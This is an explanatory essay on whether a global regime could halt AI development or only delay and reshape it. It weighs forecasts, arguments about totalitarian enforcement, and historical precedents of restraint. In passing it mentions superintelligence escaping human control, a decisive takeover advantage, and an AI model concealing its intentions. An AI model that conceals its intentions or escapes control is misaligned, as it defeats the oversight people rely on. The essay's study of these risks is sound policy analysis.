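# Could a Global Regime Halt the AI Race, or Only Change When and How Transformative AI Arrives?

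## What it means to halt, delay or reshape the arrival of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power between states at least as much as the industrial revolution did. No model has had that effect yet, but several companies are trying to build one that would. Researchers, executives and officials disagree about whether governments could stop them and, if not, what governments could still achieve. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the industrial revolution had.

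Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. "Transformative" describes AI's effect rather than its ability, so a model could be transformative by upending the economy even if the best experts still beat it at many tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets a higher bar for superintelligence, defining it as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities.

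Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which speed up the next round. Its strength can vary. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits it into a loop with three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor raises the total research effort, and more effort yields better models. The middle link may not hold, because researchers also need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. If that link or another is weak, AI could take over the work of AI research without runaway acceleration.

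Compute is the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Analysts often count it in units of one H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Compute matters to policy because it is physical. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes many thousands of advanced chips. Barnett and Scher think this makes large projects fairly visible to rival states for now.

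An AI race is a contest in which each developer or state moves faster than it would choose to because it fears that a rival will reach transformative AI first. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Two months later, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. A developer can sincerely want a slower pace and still speed up if it expects that its rivals won't wait.

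### Four aims

"Stopping AI" can mean several policies, and an objection that is fatal to one of them may leave the others standing.

The most ambitious goal is to halt AI permanently. States could sign a treaty that outlaws any training run above a fixed amount of compute, with no expiry date and no procedure for lifting the limit. The treaty would succeed only if superintelligence never arrived, so a single breach that produced it, in any country and any decade, would defeat the treaty.

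Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, propose a less demanding, conditional halt. They want a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier models until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophe, which they think could take decades of research. They also want governments to build an "Off Switch" beforehand, their name for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting on demand. They recommend it even to people who doubt that a halt will prove necessary, because a country that can monitor and restrict dangerous AI work can use the same powers against terrorists.

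Pacing slows progress at the frontier without stopping it. A government could, for instance, limit how much developers increase the compute in their largest training runs to a set percentage each year. Amodei's essay called for pacing. So does a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, to delay superintelligence to 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

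A regime could also reshape the arrival of transformative AI by changing who builds it, how many developers do, how fast the last steps are, and what safeguards apply. A law could do this without delaying arrival, for example by requiring every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, an idea that Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both support.

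People disagree about how much the manner of AI's arrival matters. Barnett and Scher compare several futures, including one in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide, and one in which private companies continue under light regulation. They judge that the national project has a low risk of misuse, because few people would have the technology, but a high risk of war and lasting authoritarian rule. Light regulation has, in their view, a high risk of misuse and a moderate risk of war. They rate the risk that humans lose control of AI as high in both. Someone who accepts these ratings will see changing who builds AI as a poor substitute for a halt, unless they worry more about war or tyranny than about loss of control.

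A single policy can serve several of these aims. A halt that collapses after five years becomes a delay, and pacing that binds only American companies may also determine which country develops transformative AI first.

### Three kinds of authority

Halting, delaying or reshaping the arrival of transformative AI needs someone to enforce it. One possible enforcer is a world state, a single authority able to coerce everyone on Earth. It would be totalitarian if it also watched and controlled nearly all of private and public life, as Stalin's government tried to do inside the Soviet Union.

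A world government could enforce a short list of prohibitions everywhere without being totalitarian, leaving the rest to elections, courts and local law. National governments already keep plutonium out of private hands without reading every citizen's letters. Whether such limited enforcement would be enough for AI depends on how easily people could develop it in secret.

A regime is a set of rules, inspections and penalties that states agree on while remaining sovereign. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, is a working example. Members give up their chemical weapons and open declared sites to inspectors from an organization in The Hague. The organization has no army and cannot arrest anyone. Each member passes its own criminal law to enforce the ban at home and restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that have not joined. A member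 may leave on 90 days' notice if it judges that its supreme interests are at stake. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which was also the last of the stocks that members had declared.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. A regime can therefore bind nearly every state and still fail to stop a determined one. The world can tolerate a lone violator with chemical weapons because they don't enable it to dominate everyone else. Superintelligence, however, might give its holder a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. In that case, a single violator could make the regime worthless.

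### Where AI stands in December 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable AI models, and their nearest followers are in China. AI models now do a good deal of AI research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, even ones that would take an experienced scientist several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

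METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at how much AI assistance speeds up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

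The doubling is a central guess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

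A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

- A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to make up the whole difference. Suppose each had supplied half of past growth: software would now have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Had software supplied two thirds, the figure would be 2.5. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.
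- Software progress in turn needs both labor and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor. The range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.
- Easy ideas run out faster when research speeds up, and the human workforce grows only at its old rate. After some months at the new pace the required boost is higher still, perhaps tenfold.

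Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelvefold, which is consistent with this. Cotra worries more that the gains will compound. If better models keep accelerating the work that produces better models, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. Davidson is more cautious, arguing that the doubling rules out the view that scarce compute would stop the gains immediately, but that the shortage could still stop them later and an explosive feedback loop remains "far from inevitable".

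### The November forecasts

METR's estimate was the main reason the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is roughly 80 percent of a doubling when compounded (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4 percent chance.

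Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters predict when two AI milestones will arrive. The first, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think this will likely happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The second, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or superintelligence, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasters give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

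The group uses several methods to reach these dates. A linear extrapolation of the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, puts the automated researcher in July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speedups that staff report gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's figure, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, since most of them rely on recent data from one company.

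The group's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the original scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. But they now think the world is five months ahead of the scenario in how much AI speeds up research.

Others read the same evidence less dramatically. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, popular extrapolations put the length of tasks that models can complete at an 80 percent success rate at 33 times the figure in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times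 the figure in Google's. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents at OpenAI finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Models also have weak judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

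These findings count against the 2027 date more than against METR's estimate. Research can go twice as fast while people still make the important decisions. A superhuman researcher would have to make those decisions too, and the evidence of rapid progress is weakest for that skill.

### Why the timetable matters

Institutions take time to build. Governments negotiated over chemical weapons for more than a decade before they signed the convention in January 1993, and it took effect more than four years later. An AI treaty signed today and ratified at that speed would come into force in 2031. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, automated researchers would have been working for years by then. Fast progress also makes a small lead matter more, because when models improve at twice the old pace, a developer six months ahead is as far ahead as a year's lead used to put it.

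Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher (make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend), and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. Mowshowitz asks for plans that would work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

One thesis is that only a totalitarian world state could stop transformative AI, because the technology is so decisive that someone would build it under any weaker authority. Another is that policy can still change when and how it arrives. The AI Futures Project takes the second position. According to Axios' *First look* at its 2040 proposal, its researchers believe that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Both theses could be true, since a regime too weak to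 prevent AI forever might still delay it by years or change who controls it.

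## The argument that only a totalitarian world state could stop AI

The thesis that only a totalitarian world state could stop AI has no single author. Several writers supplied parts of it between 1986 and 2023, often with nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) in mind as much as AI. Some of them argued only that bans would fail, and did not name an authority that could make one succeed. Put together, their claims form an argument with six premises:

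1. AI gives whoever builds it first a decisive advantage.
2. Anyone able to build it will therefore do so unless someone prevents them.
3. Falling costs keep adding to the states, companies and individuals who are able to build it.
4. A stop must therefore bind everyone, everywhere, indefinitely.
5. Only a world authority that watches everyone could enforce such a stop.
6. An authority of that kind is totalitarian, or becomes so.

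### Why early writers expected bans to fail

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a scientist who abstains from dangerous research leaves the work to others. A country that forbids the research at home lets another state take the lead, probably a more repressive one, because popular movements can win such laws only where the people hold power. Drexler compared such a ban to unilateral disarmament. With advanced AI or self-copying machines, he thought, falling even one day behind could be fatal.

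He thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising but still "almost impossible". Ordinary chemistry and computing lead to nanotechnology and AI in small, profitable steps, so negotiators would find no natural place to draw the line. A microscopic machine or a program is also much easier to hide from inspectors than a reactor. In the long run, nobody could rule out that a hacker in a basement was close to a breakthrough.

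The remaining option was force, which would require one power to conquer and occupy its nuclear-armed rivals, give up the technology itself, and then maintain "unending, omnipresent vigilance" over the whole world. Drexler comes close to describing a totalitarian world state, but he did not expect it to succeed. He thought threats would still emerge in secret, in a world that had prevented open work on defenses. He wanted activists to press instead for "selective, intelligently targeted delay," while the democracies kept their lead and used the extra time to build defenses.

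The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), was more categorical. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger of superhuman AI. Automation gives such an economic and military advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". But if every government wanted to prevent AI, that "someone else" would have to be a private group working in secret or a government that cheated. Both are credible if a secret project can be small, but less so while a frontier training run needs many thousands of advanced chips. Vinge also left some room for policy. He compared the arrival of superhuman AI to an avalanche and thought that people could still choose the initial conditions.

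Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, rejected this fatalism. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) called for "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in order to limit the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He was encouraged by the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He also praised a 1946 American plan to prevent a secret nuclear arms race without an armed world government.

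Joy acknowledged that compliance gets harder to check the more forbidden work resembles permitted work, and that these technologies have commercial uses everywhere. Inspectors would have to work "on an unprecedented scale", online as well as in laboratories, and he expected people to resist the loss of privacy and freedom. He still thought the problem could be solved if companies got new protection for their trade secrets and scientists were willing to blow the whistle on colleagues.

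The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), replied that giving up whole fields would be economic suicide and would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. Kurzweil accepted narrow bans, for instance on machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He said that he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, or how finely a ban could separate dangerous work from the rest.

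Kurzweil first brought totalitarianism into his case in 2003, when he testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He argued in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts, so nobody could give it up without giving up essentially all technology, which would take "a Brave New World totalitarian scenario". By 2005 he was arguing that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and that even this would probably fail because underground research would favor destructive uses.

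These claims concern ending technical progress in general. They may well be right, but they do not establish what it would take to enforce a narrower ban, such as one on training runs above a certain size, which would leave most of medicine, engineering and ordinary software alone. To get from Kurzweil's conclusion to the thesis about AI, one has to show that a narrow ban would inevitably broaden.

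### How a narrow ban could come to require watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that one technology might be enough to justify universal surveillance. He asks the reader to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found how to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. No government could have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from the world. A few people would want to destroy cities whatever the penalty, so the police would have to catch every one of them before they acted.

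Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable means of solving coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
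- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

He illustrates the remedy with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police. If the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output.

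Bostrom's essay gives only limited support to the thesis about AI. He proposes surveillance and global governance to make continued research safe, and he calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising". He also ties surveillance of everyone to one kind of danger, in which individuals can cause the devastation. When only states can cause it, as in an arms race that rewards whoever strikes first, the world needs an authority that can prohibit the weapon and inspect for it. Bostrom doubts that more domestic surveillance would help in that case, and thinks it could even worsen conflict between states. He names AI as a possible source of this second kind of danger.

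Universal surveillance is therefore necessary only if individuals or small groups can build the dangerous AI. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Scher) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that eventually they could. Using a published estimate of the brain's computing power, he suggests that about 10^24 arithmetic operations should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. In 2023 that much compute cost roughly $1 million. Developers have since used far more compute to train models that still have weak research judgment, so the figure is more useful for estimating what better methods might one day achieve than what a small group could do now.

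Matthew Barnett argues that a ban would erode as computing gets cheaper. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, three or four halvings would undo the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms cut the cost further, and they often come from small experiments and published ideas. To block this research, governments would need to monitor researchers worldwide and suppress what most people consider free speech. Barnett concludes that "plausibly the only way" to sustain a ban for more than a few decades is a global police state. He calls this conclusion uncertain and limits it to long pauses.

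The hardware calculation assumes that chips keep improving during the ban. A ban that also covered chip development would erode more slowly, but it would require policing another large industry.

### Permanent and temporary stops

The argument depends heavily on the premise that a stop must last indefinitely. Suppose that a ban fails with probability p in a given year, meaning that someone builds the forbidden AI before anyone can stop them. If p is the same each year and the years are independent, the ban survives n years with probability (1 − p)^n. The table gives the probability of survival for two constant risks and two that change over time.

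| Yearly risk of failure | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% throughout | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 2% at first, doubling every decade | 75% | 42% | under 0.1% |
| 2% at first, halving every decade | 86% | 80% | 75% |

A ban with any constant yearly risk of failure will almost certainly fail eventually, even under a world state. A police state that cut the risk to 0.1 percent a year would have a 95 percent chance of upholding its ban for 50 years, but only a 37 percent chance of upholding it for a thousand. So a totalitarian world state probably couldn't stop AI forever, as Drexler and Kurzweil both suspected, while an imperfect treaty might be enough to stop it for ten or twenty years. The thesis is most plausible for periods in between, which are too long for a treaty and short enough for a police state. Matthew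 Barnett's "more than a few decades" falls in that range.

A ban can be permanent only if the risk of someone breaking it keeps shrinking. In the last row of the table, the risk shrinks fast enough to give the ban about a 74 percent chance of lasting forever. Governments might achieve something like this if chip factories closed and expertise faded. Falling costs raise the risk by increasing the number of actors who could break the ban. If each capable actor independently has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking it in a given year, the combined risk for that year is about 2 percent with 20 actors, 5 percent with 50 and 63 percent with a thousand.

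A temporary halt doesn't need this kind of reliability, and one that fails early can still gain time. With a 5 percent risk of failing each year, a halt planned for ten years would last about seven and a half full years on average. The real risks are not independent, since one breach could set off others. A war or a change of government could also end a ban that had looked secure for years.

Matthew Barnett responded that a temporary halt might last longer than intended. In 2011 Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI model is safe, since a model might conceal its intentions, so a law requiring proof could delay development for decades. Governments might also be afraid to lift a long ban, because developers could suddenly use all the computing power that had accumulated during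 it. He put the chance of an open-ended restriction that delays advanced AI by more than ten years at 10 to 50 percent.

This is a good reason for the agreement that starts a halt to include a procedure for ending it. But it is also evidence against the claim that only a police state could sustain a ban. Germany is a democracy, and its ban outlasted the original plan through ordinary politics. Other countries went on building reactors, so the example is weak evidence about a worldwide ban. It does show that political support for a restriction can continue after the emergency that prompted it has ended.

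### One world state or a few states acting together

A ban can bind everyone without a single authority enforcing it. As long as frontier AI depends on large numbers of advanced chips, the states that make and control those chips could agree to stop and refuse to supply anyone who continued. They could also threaten force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. That could start a war, but it would not require a world state. Bostrom likewise notes that one superpower's dominance could, in theory, provide the capacity to govern the worst dangers.

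Matthew Barnett thinks cooperation of this sort would break down, and compares it to efforts to close tax havens. Governments share an interest in closing the havens but have repeatedly failed, because any country that sets a low tax rate attracts capital from the others. A country that broke an AI ban would gain far more, and he suggests it might be richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

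States may be tempted to become AI havens just as some are tempted to become tax havens, but an AI haven would be harder to create. A small country can become a tax haven by passing a law. To become an AI haven, it would need chips, electricity and engineers, and it would have to withstand pressure from powerful states that believed their survival was at risk. Those states tolerate tax havens partly because the damage is bearable. They would have more reason to stop a country from building AI, because the decisive advantage that tempted it would threaten all its rivals.

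A government that expected superintelligence to escape human control would also see no advantage in building it first. So even if AI gives a decisive advantage to whoever controls it, whether everyone able to build it will do so depends on what leaders believe about the danger, and they may disagree. One government confident that it can keep control is enough to break a ban that all the others support.

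Cooperation among a few states is also fragile because no higher authority can hold them to it. The United States and China could deny chips to everyone else and still suspect each other. Drexler asked whether a conquering power could be trusted to suppress its own advances, and the same doubt applies to two powers acting together. A world state would remove the rivalry. Without one, the ban lasts only as long as each major power prefers mutual restraint to a race.

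### Controlling one technology or all of life

How closely an authority would have to watch people depends on the smallest project that could produce the forbidden AI. If it takes a data center that draws as much power as a town, inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of sites. If it takes a few hundred chips, they need to know who owns chips and what the owners use them for. If a laptop is enough, they face something like Bostrom's imaginary world in which people can make nuclear weapons from materials like glass and batteries. The ban requires them to watch everyone only in this last case.

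The thesis assumes that the laptop case is the normal one. That forecast about costs could come true, and Drexler's point about small steps makes it more worrying, since any limit on compute is somewhat arbitrary and governments would have to lower it as algorithms improved. A regime that began by inspecting a few hundred data centers could be inspecting universities ten years later. But this expansion would take time, and it gives no reason to expect a police state at the start.

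Even an authority that watched everyone need not be totalitarian. The surveillance Bostrom describes could in principle serve an elected government with limited powers, and it includes automatic blurring of intimate body parts and close monitoring of the officers. The second half of the argument begins with whether such a government would stay within its limits.

### Whether the cure would be worse than the disease

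Someone could accept that a world state is able to stop AI and still oppose the attempt. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same 2023 debate as Matthew Barnett, thought that governments would probably never agree on an effective worldwide pause. She also thought that if they did, the institutions enforcing it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe in itself.

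The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, that a worldwide tyranny might never end. Past totalitarian regimes lost wars, or they softened after a dictator died and less committed successors took over. People could also see from free countries nearby that a better life was possible. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no free neighbors for comparison, and new technology could help its rulers detect dissent and perhaps live much longer. Caplan guessed there was a 5 percent chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more.

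Bostrom has the same concern. He calls such a world order a "single point of failure", because a regime taken over by a pernicious ideology might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. He does not say in his essay whether the protection would be worth this danger.

Matthew Barnett adds that the damage could outlast the ban. Decades after reunification, East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do. He takes this as a sign that habits formed under a repressive government persist. The case also supports Caplan's point about neighbors, because East Germany had a freer and richer Germany next door to join, while the subjects of a world state would have no such neighbor.

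A police state might even create more of the people it was meant to catch. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the small group who would destroy civilization if they could. His main example is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about how terrorists form, and Ćirković presents the claim as a hypothesis. He recommends that researchers map the space of possible technologies in advance, so that governments can restrict the few dangerous branches and leave everyone else alone.

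How much this argument should count depends on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is. Suppose that enforcing a ban would add 5 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny, and that tyranny and an AI catastrophe are equally bad. Someone who thinks the ban would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 5 percent should support it, but someone who puts the chance at only 3 percent without a ban should oppose it, because the ban could remove at most 3 points. Matthew Barnett reasons similarly. He would accept a global police state if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence in 2023 fell well short of that, partly because GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality.

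The calculation should also include the chance of tyranny without a ban, which Barnett and Scher rate as high if the US government races to build advanced AI. Advanced AI would be useful for surveillance and repression whoever built it. A ban enforced by inspecting data centers could therefore lower the overall risk of tyranny, even if one enforced by neck tags would raise it.

### The reply from advocates of a ban

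Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and they deny that this would lead to tyranny. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies. One more ban would matter a great deal to the AI industry but would be "a drop in the bucket" for the state. They see no reason why an AI treaty would bring totalitarianism when nuclear arms treaties did not. They add that the treaty would apply to governments as well as companies, so no state would gain a monopoly on the technology.

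As long as leading models need so much hardware, inspectors could enforce a ban without entering people's homes, so an effective ban would not have to end in a police state.

But Yudkowsky and Soares's assurance about privacy holds only if the world soon stops improving chips and algorithms. Otherwise, they say, it may be possible in ten years to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop. They do not explain in this reply what governments should do if they act too late, which is the situation Matthew Barnett has in mind.

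They also leave open how governments would stop research into algorithms. Nuclear controls rely heavily on the difficulty of producing uranium and plutonium, but testing an idea for a better training method may take only a few people and a modest computer. Governments could slow progress a good deal by forbidding publication and breaking up the large research teams, but the closer they tried to get to stopping it entirely, the more they would have to know about what individual scientists were thinking and saying to each other.

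The nuclear treaties also did not have to work every time, which is partly why they did not require a police state. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and the world has so far survived. A ban on superintelligence might have to work every time, so governments would want far more certainty than nuclear inspectors have ever provided, and might accept much more intrusive methods to get it.

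## Whether states have ever held back a decisive technology

The case for a totalitarian world state assumes that anyone able to build a decisive technology will build it unless someone stops them. History is a partial test of this assumption. People have left many useful technologies unbuilt, and states have given up some weapons they already had. But few of those technologies promised a decisive advantage, and people and states were less likely to hold back when one did.

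### The case for inevitability

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for it called "military–economic adaptationism". In his account, societies can choose their technologies, but competition in trade and war narrows the range of technologies that survive. A society that rejects a powerful weapon or a productive machine must eventually copy its rivals or lose ground to them.

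Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years, which did them little harm while no foreign power threatened the islands. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy.

Dafoe thought that determinists and their critics could both be right, depending mainly on the scale they consider. Competition may determine which technologies exist after several centuries, while what one country does in a given decade depends on laws, budgets and personalities. Choices matter more on this smaller scale, which is the relevant one for whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2040.

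Matthew Barnett, who doubted in 2023 that a long AI ban could survive without a police state, has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor. They expect people to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now.

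Much of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Two men independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that developed apart also converged. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, street grids, a monarch and a standing army.

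These examples show that several people tend to find an invention once it is possible and they are looking for it, but not what happens when governments forbid the search. The pattern also has exceptions. The Aztecs had no wheeled transport, and weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in *No True Scotland*, also warns against circular reasoning. Defining "civilizations" as the societies that developed writing and monumental stone buildings guarantees that all civilizations converged on them.

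Matthew Barnett and his co-authors accept that governments can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, or one that pays off slowly, such as human cloning. They think efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, though delay or regulation may still be possible. Their position therefore rules out a permanent halt but not pacing. Luke Drago, a technology founder who replied to them in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others.

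### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that economic forces are weaker than most people think. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace also criticizes people who treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

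Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for Verfassungsblog, describes some of the stranger ones. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. The list also includes AI, because in the early 1990s the US military's research agency gave up a ten-year program to build "machines that think".

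Maas thinks such cases are easy to overlook, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and forget the ones nobody built. He admits that the reasons for restraint are hard to untangle. Teller's bomb, for example, would have added little to arsenals that could already destroy any city. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that gasoline cars were more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. His list is good evidence that people make real choices about technology, but weaker evidence that states would hold back a weapon their leaders believe would decide a war.

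### Nine attempts at restraint

The table compares attempts to limit dangerous technologies, dated by signature or announcement.

| Attempt | Incentive to defect | Effect on the technology | How cheating came to light | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Very strong | None | No agreement to break | Proposed UN authority, with no vetoes on punishment |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Strong for threatened states | Slower spread | Inspectors, spies and defectors, often late | Inspectors, Security Council, pressure from allies |
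| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Moderate | Stopped in some states, secret in others | Defectors, after more than a decade | No inspectorate |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Moderate | Months of delay, then safer methods | No known breach | Fellow scientists, then funders |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Weak once substitutes existed | Almost complete stop | Air samples | Trade restrictions and aid |
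| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Weak for major powers | End of declared stocks, some later use | Inspectors and investigations of attacks | Inspectorate and national laws |
| Human cloning bans, from 1997 | Weak | Stopped so far | No confirmed birth | National laws and medical norms |
| New START, 2010 | Moderate | Cap on numbers until 2026 | Inspections, later only intelligence | Each side's threat to build more |
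| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Strong | Several years of delay | Inspectors | Sanctions, later airstrikes |

Restraint worked best where states gave up little. The Montreal Protocol phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because manufacturers had substitutes and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Compliance was also easy to check. In 2018 atmospheric scientists noticed that emissions of a banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterward. Chemical weapons were also of limited use to armies with better ways to fight, so the large powers could give them up and accept inspections of their chemical industries.

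Human cloning is a weaker precedent than it looks. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, yet no cloned human has been confirmed. Grace notes that countries refrained largely without explicit coordination, even though cloning could have made them more competitive. Mechanize's founders reply that any advantage would take decades to appear. Their argument is stronger, because a cloned child takes twenty years to grow up and a government gains little by being a year ahead of its rivals.

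The recombinant DNA moratorium is a better model for a short pause. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that moved genes between organisms. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar replaced the moratorium with rules that matched each experiment's containment to its risk. American funders made such rules a condition of their grants in 1976. By 1978, researchers had engineered bacteria to produce human insulin. The pause changed how scientists did the work and delayed it only briefly. But the field was small, most of its members relied on public grants, and they had no large commercial product to lose.

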